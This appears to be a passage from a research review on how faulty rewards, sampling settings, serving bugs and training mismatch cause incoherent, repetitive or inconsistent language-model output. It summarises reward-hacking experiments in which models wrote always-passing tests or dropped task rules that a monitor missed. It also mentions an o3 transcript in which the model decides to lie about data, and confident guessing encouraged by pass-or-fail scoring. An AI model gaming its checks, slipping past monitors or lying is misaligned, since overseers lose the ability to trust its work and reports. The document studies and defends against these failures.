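Roytburg and colleagues also checked whether open reward models favour reasoning that helps a weaker model. They used two reward models that score a whole response and one that scores each step. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, the correlation between reward and usefulness was between −0.09 and +0.02. When they compared averages for each model and dataset, they found a weak negative correlation for the two whole-response reward models, but it almost vanished when they restricted the comparison to the 1,761 problems.

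So a policy trained against one of these reward models would probably have little incentive to explain itself to a weaker reader, and equally little to become obscure. Gaps like this in the reward let reasoning drift. The implications for human readers are less clear, since the small models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters and may need help that people don't.

### Whether unreadable reasoning is the default

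The best-known examples come from OpenAI's o3. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* discusses a transcript that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, in which o3 decides to lie about scientific data. Its reasoning includes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions". The word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The strange words were more common on science questions than in tests of scheming, so they are not just a product of unusual test scenarios.

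AI safety researchers disagree about whether rewarding correct answers produces unreadable reasoning by default. Those who think it does point to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first teaching it to reason from worked examples. Its reasoning was repetitive and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added such examples and a reward for consistent language when it made R1. They also argue that other companies' models may reason readably because training put pressure on their reasoning, either deliberately or by accident, as with Anthropic's grading errors. People's private notes drift into shorthand too, and many developers penalise length, which should encourage compression.

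Sceptics reply that o3 is an outlier, since no other developer's models write like it. Gemini, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek models all reason in something much closer to ordinary English, and several of them are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. An answer-only reward doesn't reward good grammar either, yet most reasoning remains grammatical. Sceptics therefore think the outcome depends on the details of each case, especially the text a model starts from.

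The sceptics also complain that the default view is hard to test. The view's proponents count unreadable reasoning as support, and they can explain readable reasoning by supposing that the developer did something to keep it readable. The objection is fair when people argue only from finished models, but a developer that knows how it trained its model can check whether that explanation is true.

Some readers of Jose's survey suspected that the gibberish arose because the companies hosting the open models had run them badly. Jose's reply seems to have shown that bad hosting can't explain all of it, but people who use R1 a lot still say its reasoning is usually clear. The survey's average illegibility scores (higher is worse) were 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. That difference is small, given how much DeepSeek did to make R1's reasoning readable. Either that work achieved less than people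 assume, or the judge is poor at telling the two models apart.

Transcripts of o3 from before its safety training are more useful than any comparison between companies because they separate two symptoms, ordinary words used in new senses and endless repetition. At that stage the model already used words in new senses, and it did so more as reinforcement learning went on. The repetition was mostly absent and seems to have come from the later safety training, which used worked examples that included reasoning. In one transcript from an OpenAI model, the same 14-word phrase appears 14 times before the model moves on. It would be a mistake to cite such repetition as an effect of rewarding correct answers.

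Answer-only rewards therefore probably allow the language of reasoning to drift, and sometimes it does. There is little evidence for any stronger claim. A developer could settle the matter by training several starting models on answer-only rewards, with no pressure on the reasoning, and publishing random transcripts from each stage. If all the models drifted as far as o3, the default view would be right.

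### Different mistakes on every attempt

Reasoning can also be readable every time and lead somewhere different every time. Hägele and colleagues measure this with error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from scatter between samples. Their main version has the model assign a probability to each option instead of just picking one. If $f_i$ is the set of probabilities in sample $i$, then

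$$\text{bias}^2 = -\log \bar f(\text{right answer}), \qquad \text{variance} = \text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f_i)$$

where $\bar f$ is the geometric mean of the samples, rescaled to sum to 1. Take a question with two options and just two samples:

| Probability given to the right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
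| 80%, then 20% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 99%, then 1% | 2.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.70 |
| 1%, then 1% | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models give the same answer on average, and the measure separates them by how much their answers vary around that average. But it gives 0 both to a model that always reports complete uncertainty and to one that is always confidently wrong.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the higher its error-incoherence, which is the share of its error that came from scatter. Difficulty explains part of this, since models reason longer on hard questions. The researchers therefore also split repeated attempts at the same question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about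 equally accurate, but the half with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence.

Telling a model to reason for longer had a different effect. A larger reasoning budget made most of the models more accurate and slightly more consistent. One way to reconcile the two findings is that an unusually long attempt is often a sign that the model has got lost, while a larger budget gives it time to notice and recover. (Hägele and colleagues also suspect that error correction explains the benefit of the budget.)

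The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate test, small networks learned to copy the steps of a simple optimisation program, and increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance.

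Averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts, but it does not reduce bias, meaning mistakes the model makes every time. If half the error is variance, averaging four attempts cuts total error by 37.5% and lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2.

### Error-incoherence as a test for distorted rewards

A wrong reward can lower a model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, even though the name suggests it would rise. For example, a model might answer each of 100 questions correctly 90% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. Its total squared error is 20, of which 18 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.90. If training on a faulty answer key then makes it always give the wrong answer on five of the questions, and nothing else changes, its total error rises to 29 but its error-incoherence falls to 0.59.

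Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

Bias includes both the model's average departure from what training rewarded and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Reward distortion contributes to that gap. The researchers believe their own tasks had no meaningful misspecification, but they expect this gap to become the dominant source of error where the training objective is poorly specified, as capable models reduce the other errors. Their experiments provide evidence about how models fail on long tasks, but almost none about which rewards make them fail, because they don't compare a sound reward with a distorted one.

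RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's technical definition of "incoherent" has little to do with the ordinary one. A very accurate model can have a high incoherence score, as an earlier table showed, while a broken model that gave the same output for every input would score as perfectly coherent. He also argues that the abstract overstates the results on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

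A reply from the paper's side accepted part of this criticism. It conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, disputed the separate charge that the paper rules out deceptive models by assumption. He argued that a deceptive model that reliably achieved the wrong outcome would show up as bias.

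*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can support almost any of them. Answers from the longer half of the attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if the models were equally reliable at any length. This seems to me a real gap in the original analysis, because comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty but not for how many answers a longer argument can support.

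*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure groups together failures that need different fixes. A model might lose track of something it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or have all the facts and weigh them badly. The post predicts that the first is the most common and suggests testing this by repeating the forgotten information just before the decision to see whether the mistake goes away. Only the third looks much like a distorted reward, though a reward that never penalised a model for failing to check could also cause the second.

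### Rewording the question

Brittleness requires a different test, because a model can be perfectly consistent on each wording of a question and still answer two wordings differently. Errica and colleagues (2025), whose work Hägele and colleagues cite, developed measures of a model's sensitivity and consistency when the prompt changes. The variance in such tests splits neatly:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a wording} + \text{variance between wordings}$$

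The first term is inconsistency across samples and the second is brittleness. Suppose that reinforcement learning had the following effect on a question with two wordings:

| | Right with wording A | Right with wording B | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 45% | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

Overall accuracy is 50% and total variance is 0.25 both before and after training. A survey that picked a wording at random for each sample would show no change, even though training had replaced almost pure inconsistency with pure brittleness.

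Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each prompt reinforces whichever answer it already favours. If it slightly prefers 63 under one wording of a question and 36 under another, training could turn these preferences into two fixed answers. This won't necessarily happen, because the model uses the same parameters for both wordings, and training may pull both towards one answer.

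Few studies have reworded the same questions before and after reinforcement learning. The navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues came close to this design. It tested a model with changed direction words before and after training, and reinforcement learning improved performance on the changed words. The irrelevant prompt that raised a Qwen model's maths score by 19.4 points did so before any reinforcement learning, so brittleness in a finished model may not come from the reward. Neither experiment compared a sound reward with a distorted one, so neither tested whether distortion makes a model brittle.

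### Why pass-or-fail scoring rewards guessing

Rewarding guesses is a common distortion that is easier to connect with inconsistent answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

Under pass-or-fail scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" for any $p$ above zero, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday. The reward is distorted even if the scorer grades every answer accurately, because most users would much rather hear "I don't know" than a made-up date.

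GRPO turns this incentive into an update. Suppose a model answers a question sixteen times, admits ignorance in twelve and guesses in four, and one guess is right. The table shows the weight of each answer, first with pass-or-fail scoring and then with a point deducted for wrong answers:

| | Pass or fail | Wrong answers lose a point |
|---|---|---|
| The right guess | +3.9 | +2.3 |
| Each of three wrong guesses | −0.3 | −1.8 |
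| Each of twelve "I don't know"s | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| All four guesses together | +3.1 | −3.1 |

With pass-or-fail scoring, the training update discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, and guessing becomes more common overall. Deducting a point for wrong answers reverses this.

Kalai and colleagues propose a general version for benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for guessing is then

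$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 (the paper has 2, apparently by mistake) and 90% means 9. Stating the threshold matters, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are each guessing at how much caution the scorer wants.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used pass-or-fail scoring with no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Their argument is mainly about these benchmarks, which developers use to decide whether a model has improved. The same arithmetic applies when the pass-or-fail score is the training reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which may give higher scores to confident and detailed answers whether or not they are accurate.

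Guessed answers are usually fluent, and guessing is not incoherent in itself. Kalai and colleagues leave nonsense out of their main analysis because leading models rarely produce it. But a model that guesses without strongly favouring one answer will give different answers on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. Pass-or-fail scoring can therefore increase inconsistency across samples by leading the model to guess various dates instead of consistently saying "I don't know". If training then reinforced one lucky guess, the model might instead settle on that answer.

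Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining alone, before any reward is applied, produces false statements even when the training text has no errors, because a model can't work out arbitrary facts from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training often removes some kinds of false statement, such as common misconceptions, and on their account pass-or-fail scoring mainly explains why confident guesses survive it.

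### Guessing rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions in 42 subjects and a score that punishes wrong answers, for much the same reason that Kalai and colleagues give. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including refusals:

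$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{refusals}}$$

If partly correct answers are ignored, a model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines 45 has the same rate, although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A year before that, the rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

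These rates are high for some of the most capable models available, and they show that the habit Kalai and colleagues describe is still common, though not that pass-or-fail rewards cause it. The fall from 92% to 51% could be due to a new penalty for wrong answers, more worked examples in which the model declines to answer, or a better ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. The later rise to 59% may not be due to a change in OpenAI's rewards either, because GPT-6.2 Astra differs from GPT-6 Astra in other ways and the test has changed since its launch. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for version 1.1.

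A low rate doesn't prove that the reward was good either. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' September 2026 ranking, *All evaluations*, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question, because it then declines nearly all the ones it would get wrong.

The company's overall index now counts both accuracy (weighted at 10%) and guessing (5%). This changes the incentive to guess but does not remove it. For a model that is right half the time and guesses on half of the rest, replacing a refusal with a guess raises the index only if the guess has better than a two-thirds chance of being right. Developers who train towards such an index would have a reason to discourage wild guesses, but only they can see whether they do so through the reward.

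## Repairs to the reward, and other causes of the same symptoms

Changing one thing in a single model's training can isolate the effect of a faulty reward. A survey can't, because the models it compares differ in other ways too. If the reward causes a symptom, changing only the reward should change how often the symptom appears. A symptom with another cause should also appear under a sound reward.

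Repairs differ in how well they test whether the reward caused the symptom. Removing the suspect reward is the cleanest test. Penalizing the symptom is a weaker one, because a penalty for stray Chinese words will make them rarer whatever caused them. Some newer repairs keep the faulty reward but change how the model learns from it. If one of these works, the faulty reward could not have caused the damage on its own.

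### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards for right answers and correct formatting. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning. The run had a KL penalty (β = 0.001), but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, about 25 times in all. After each replacement, the penalty applied only to new drift.

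For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

If 5% of the words are in the wrong language, the response loses 0.05 points, while a right answer earns one point. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so this small loss can have a large effect when the scores are otherwise equal. When half of 16 responses are right, losing 0.05 points lowers a response's weight by only about 0.1. When all 16 are right and only one mixes languages, its weight is about −3.9, the lowest possible. So the term probably has most of its effect on problems that the model always solves or always fails.

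R1 also started from thousands of examples of readable reasoning, so comparing it with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. DeepSeek therefore ran a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from the same examples. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the language reward, but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on a maths benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

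This is good evidence that examples of readable reasoning don't prevent language mixing by themselves, and that a small change to the reward does. It doesn't show that the original reward favoured mixing. Coding performance may have fallen slightly because mixing helped the model a little, or because the extra term diverted some of the training from getting answers right. Checking whether mixed solutions were right more often than unmixed solutions to the same problems would help to decide between these explanations.

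### Withholding the reward from broken text

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair aimed directly at text breakdown. The models read a mathematical proof, write a long analysis and end with a verdict on whether the proof is valid. The reward depends only on the verdict. Even a random verdict is right half the time, so a garbled analysis often earns full reward.

Before training collapsed, the models began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves and jump to verdicts with little justification. In the cases the researchers inspected, severe degradation often followed within 5 to 10 training steps. To fix this, they added a second language model that checks each analysis for such oddities without judging the mathematics. If it finds any, the response doesn't count as valid for the reward, even when the verdict is right.

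Yang and colleagues explain the collapse as self-reinforcement, in which rewarded oddities become more common and so receive even more reward. This explanation seems incomplete. Under the earlier formula for how traits spread, garbled analyses would have to score higher on average than clear ones to become more common, but they are unlikely to reach the right verdict more often.

Another fault that they identified may supply the missing push. Training recipes differ in how much a long response counts. Suppose two responses, of 200 and 1,800 tokens, earn the same reward:

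| Weighting | Total weight of the short response | Total weight of the long response |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each response | 50% | 50% |
| Equal for each token | 10% | 90% |
| The mixture used in *ProofVerifier* | 34% | 66% |

Weighting every token equally in the update encouraged longer and longer responses, often full of repetition. When each response had equal weight instead, every token of a short response had more influence, which favoured brief, superficial approvals of a proof. The update formula can therefore make a model repetitive even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

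With both repairs, training ran for more than 300 steps. Accuracy on the team's own test set rose from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. These gains reflect the two repairs and the new training data together, so they don't measure the fluency check's contribution.

### Reward models that are harder to fool

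Older repairs were meant to improve the reward model itself. One was to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. If each of three models overrates 1 broken answer in 100, and their mistakes are independent, all three overrate only 1 in a million. But models trained on similar comparisons tend to share mistakes, and if all three overrate the same answers, the ensemble is no better than one model.

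An information-bottleneck reward model predicts people's preferences from a compressed summary of each answer, which is meant to discard irrelevant details. But the summary still keeps a detail such as length if it helps predict what raters choose, even when the raters are wrong to care about it.

Related designs split the score into parts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites ODIN, which isolates the effect of length, and Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The paper's own method, GRAFT, controls which parameters learn from the score instead of trying to correct it.

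### Learning the cheat in removable parameters

Developers can use a monitor, a program or model that looks for cheating, and subtract points whenever it flags an answer. The trouble is that this also rewards cheating the monitor can't see. GRAFT uses the monitor differently:

1. Add two small sets of neurons to the model, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Freeze the original parameters.
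2. Let the model answer with both adapters switched on, and score the answers with the faulty reward.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, update only the forget adapter. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model on other tasks with the forget adapter switched off, so that it learns to work without it.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The largest reinforcement learning test used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it wrote both the solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the first of these.

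Penalizing flagged answers stopped the model from writing tests that always pass, but the model removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind dropped almost to zero after the forget adapter was deleted. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. The monitor's sorting of the updates was essential, because in a control run that used both adapters but ignored the monitor, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers after the forget adapter was deleted.

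One of the smaller tests resembles the goblin case. A 135-million-parameter model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and the faulty reward gave an extra 0.1 points for "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", and when a penalty was added, the model learned to say that a banana is indeed yellow. If OpenAI had penalised only the word "goblin", its model might likewise have switched to a similar word, such as "imp".

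Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, acknowledge that they tested only small models and simple monitors. They also chose settings in which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in ordinary training. GRAFT often scored worse than a penalty on the intended task, because some useful learning ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed.

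These experiments measure cheating, not readability. In principle, the monitor could flag repetition or language mixing instead, and the model would have less incentive to produce new forms of bad text that the monitor misses.

### Restricting the direction of updates

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the reward unchanged. A model's parameters form large matrices, and a standard decomposition splits the change in each matrix during training into directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for. In a run without cheating, the main directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run where the model learned to cheat, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

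Their repair first trains the model briefly on clean worked examples and records the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, it then replaces each update $G$ with

$$G^{\parallel} = U\,\Lambda\,U^{\top} G$$

where the columns of $U$ are the recorded directions and $\Lambda$ weights them by importance. This discards every part of the update that points elsewhere.

They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured the true reward with the loophole closed:

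| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on large or unstable updates | 0.509 | 0.390 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The same faulty reward ruined one model and left another intact, which shows how much the update rule matters. But the method may only postpone the problem. The runs with five and ten directions lasted until about step 200, and the stated batch sizes imply that two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the last column reports results from just before those runs failed. Only the run with one direction lasted the full 400 steps. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and the method needs some clean data to find the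 trusted directions.

Two repairs discussed earlier fall short in other ways. In the gold-model experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Describing the reward to the model made its cheating easier to see but only slightly less frequent.

### Did OpenAI's goblin repair work?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking's output fell. The drop is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring a personality removes a prompt without changing the model's parameters. Nerdy had accounted for two-thirds of all the mentions, so the total would have fallen by about two-thirds even if the model had kept every habit it had learned.

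GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its mentions of goblins rose again without the personality. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt in its coding tool, Codex, which again treats the symptom. In training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the data. Doing both is sensible for a product, but it means a later fall in mentions couldn't show which change mattered.

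### Faults in serving a finished model

Some incoherent text comes from the servers that run a model rather than from its training. In August 2025, some people who asked Claude a question in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a change on 25 August that misconfigured servers using Google's TPU chips. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which also put obvious syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

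The stray characters didn't appear when other companies' platforms served Claude. A habit learned from a reward is stored in the parameters, so it should appear on any hardware. This is evidence that the characters had a different cause from R1-Zero's language mixing, though a reader who saw only the answers might have blamed the same cause for both.

A second fault looked more like inconsistency across samples. To pick Claude's next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. A compiler bug sometimes made the fast approximate search for these candidates drop the most probable token. Whether this happened depended on unrelated things, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

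The third fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people kept getting bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

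### Training collapse under a correct reward

Reinforcement learning systems usually run two copies of the model on different software. One copy writes answers quickly and the other calculates the updates. They have the same parameters, but they round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to each token. If these differences are random and typically 1% per token, the two copies' probabilities for a 10,000-token answer will typically differ by a factor of nearly 3.

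*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a direct test of whether this mismatch matters. The researchers built a version of the answer-generating software whose probabilities exactly match the training software's, then trained Qwen3 models with and without it, using the same reward. With ordinary software, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on a maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With matched software, the model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

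They also checked whether each update moved token probabilities in the direction implied by the reward. In the first ten steps of a smaller run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction. With matched software, none did. These reversed changes affect the model as a distorted reward would, even though every score was correct.

A large disagreement between the answering and training copies of a model on a single token can be enough to cause trouble. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes sequences in which the typical disagreement was about 0.001, but one token had a probability above 0.4 in the answering copy and only about 0.01 in the training copy. Such tokens became more common as entropy exploded. This failure is different from the collapse onto a boxed 1 in self-training. Discarding the affected data kept it out of training.

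Researchers disagree about the root cause. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in the older FP16 format. They selected 1,460 maths problems that a small model already solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound training method should reach nearly 100%. Standard GRPO with BF16 peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed, while training with FP16 reached about 99%.

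Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in their experiment. The mismatch grew during training, but cutting the learning rate (the size of each update) to a tenth kept it small. The average response tripled in length well before the collapse, so they used this increase as a signal to start shrinking the updates. In their theory, longer responses can make updates less accurate, because the upper limit on the error in each update grows with the square of the number of tokens.

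These findings are compatible if rounding causes the initial disagreement and large updates push the model towards parameters where rounding matters more. Either way, the reward isn't the cause, though it could make the problem worse, for example by favouring long responses. Training with sound and faulty rewards, each on matched and unmatched software, would show whether the effects of the two problems add together.

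An accurate reward can also fail because a task is too hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained on code edits that it almost never got right. Within 30 steps, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that confused the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn. Training on worked examples beforehand made one model stable, but the other still collapsed occasionally.

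A training run can collapse once and not again under the same set-up. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a Gemma 4 run in which both accuracy and the reward for correct formatting fell to zero. A rerun with the same random seeds did not collapse. A single collapse under a noisy reward, like some of those in the earlier experiments, is therefore weak evidence that the reward was the cause, unless runs with correct scores do not collapse on the same software. The collapses under majority voting are stronger evidence because they happened repeatedly and training on fixed labels stayed stable.

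### Loops and stray words from sampling

A trained model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. The rule's main setting is the temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising the temperature makes the most probable token less likely to be picked and improbable tokens more likely.

In one invented situation, the model has begun to repeat itself, with a 70% chance of repeating again and a 30% chance of one other continuation. In another, one sensible token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 senseless ones share the remaining 1%.

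| Temperature | Chance of at least 20 more repeats | Chance that the next token is senseless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the most probable token) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 0.02% | 20% |

The same model can loop forever at one sampling setting and write nonsense at another. Loops are hard to escape because each repetition makes the next more probable. Many systems discard improbable tokens before choosing the next one. To avoid nonsensical output, Anthropic typically keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability.

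Temperature matters during training too. In the second reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek lowered it from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text.

Sampling and reward can also cause a symptom together. If training raises the chance of a repeat from 30% to 70%, that training causes the model to loop at temperature 0. A symptom that goes away at another temperature may still come partly from the reward, so the model from before reinforcement learning is worth testing at the same settings.

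### Tests that separate the causes

The cheapest tests come first:

- **Change the hardware or the sampling settings.** This needs no training. If the symptom disappears on other hardware, the serving system is at fault.
- **Compare checkpoints from just before and just after reinforcement learning.** A rise points to that stage of training but not necessarily to the reward, because software mismatch and token weighting act there too. The checkpoints need to be close to the stage in question, because later training can add symptoms of its own, as it seems to have done with o3's repetition.
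- **Score matched outputs with and without the symptom.** A preference for answers with the symptom points to the reward, as it did in the goblin case. Apollo Research's framework takes this idea further.
- **Retrain with the suspect reward removed.** This is the most expensive test and the most convincing, provided that everything else stays the same and each version runs several times.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Tests that separate them |
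|---|---|---|
| Unrequested change of language | Reward that ignores the reasoning; reward that favours mixed text; serving fault | Run the same parameters on other hardware; score matched outputs; retrain with and without a language reward |
| Repetition | Low temperature; extra weight for long responses; reward for confidence; worked examples | Raise the temperature; compare checkpoints around each training stage; retrain with different token weights |
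| Stray or senseless tokens | High temperature; serving fault; software mismatch in training; reward the model can earn with nonsense | Lower the temperature; change hardware; retrain on matched software; score the nonsense |
| Very short or empty responses | Checker that accepts them; task that is too hard | Score an empty response; retrain on easier problems |
| Sudden collapse in training | Exploitable reward; software mismatch; updates that are too large; chance | Repeat the run; use correct scores on the same software; match the software |
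| Verbal tic | Reward that favours it; prompt; reused outputs | Remove the prompt; swap the word and score again; retrain without the reward but with the same data |
| Reasoning that contradicts the answer | Wrong answer key; answer-only reward; sequence memorised in pretraining | Test the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning; retrain with the label corrected |
| Different answers to the same question | Reward for guessing; high temperature; serving fault | Fix the hardware and lower the temperature; retrain with a penalty for wrong answers |
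| Large change after a small rewording | Habit tied to a cue in training; narrow training tasks; weakness from pretraining | Sample each wording repeatedly before and after training; retrain with a sound reward |
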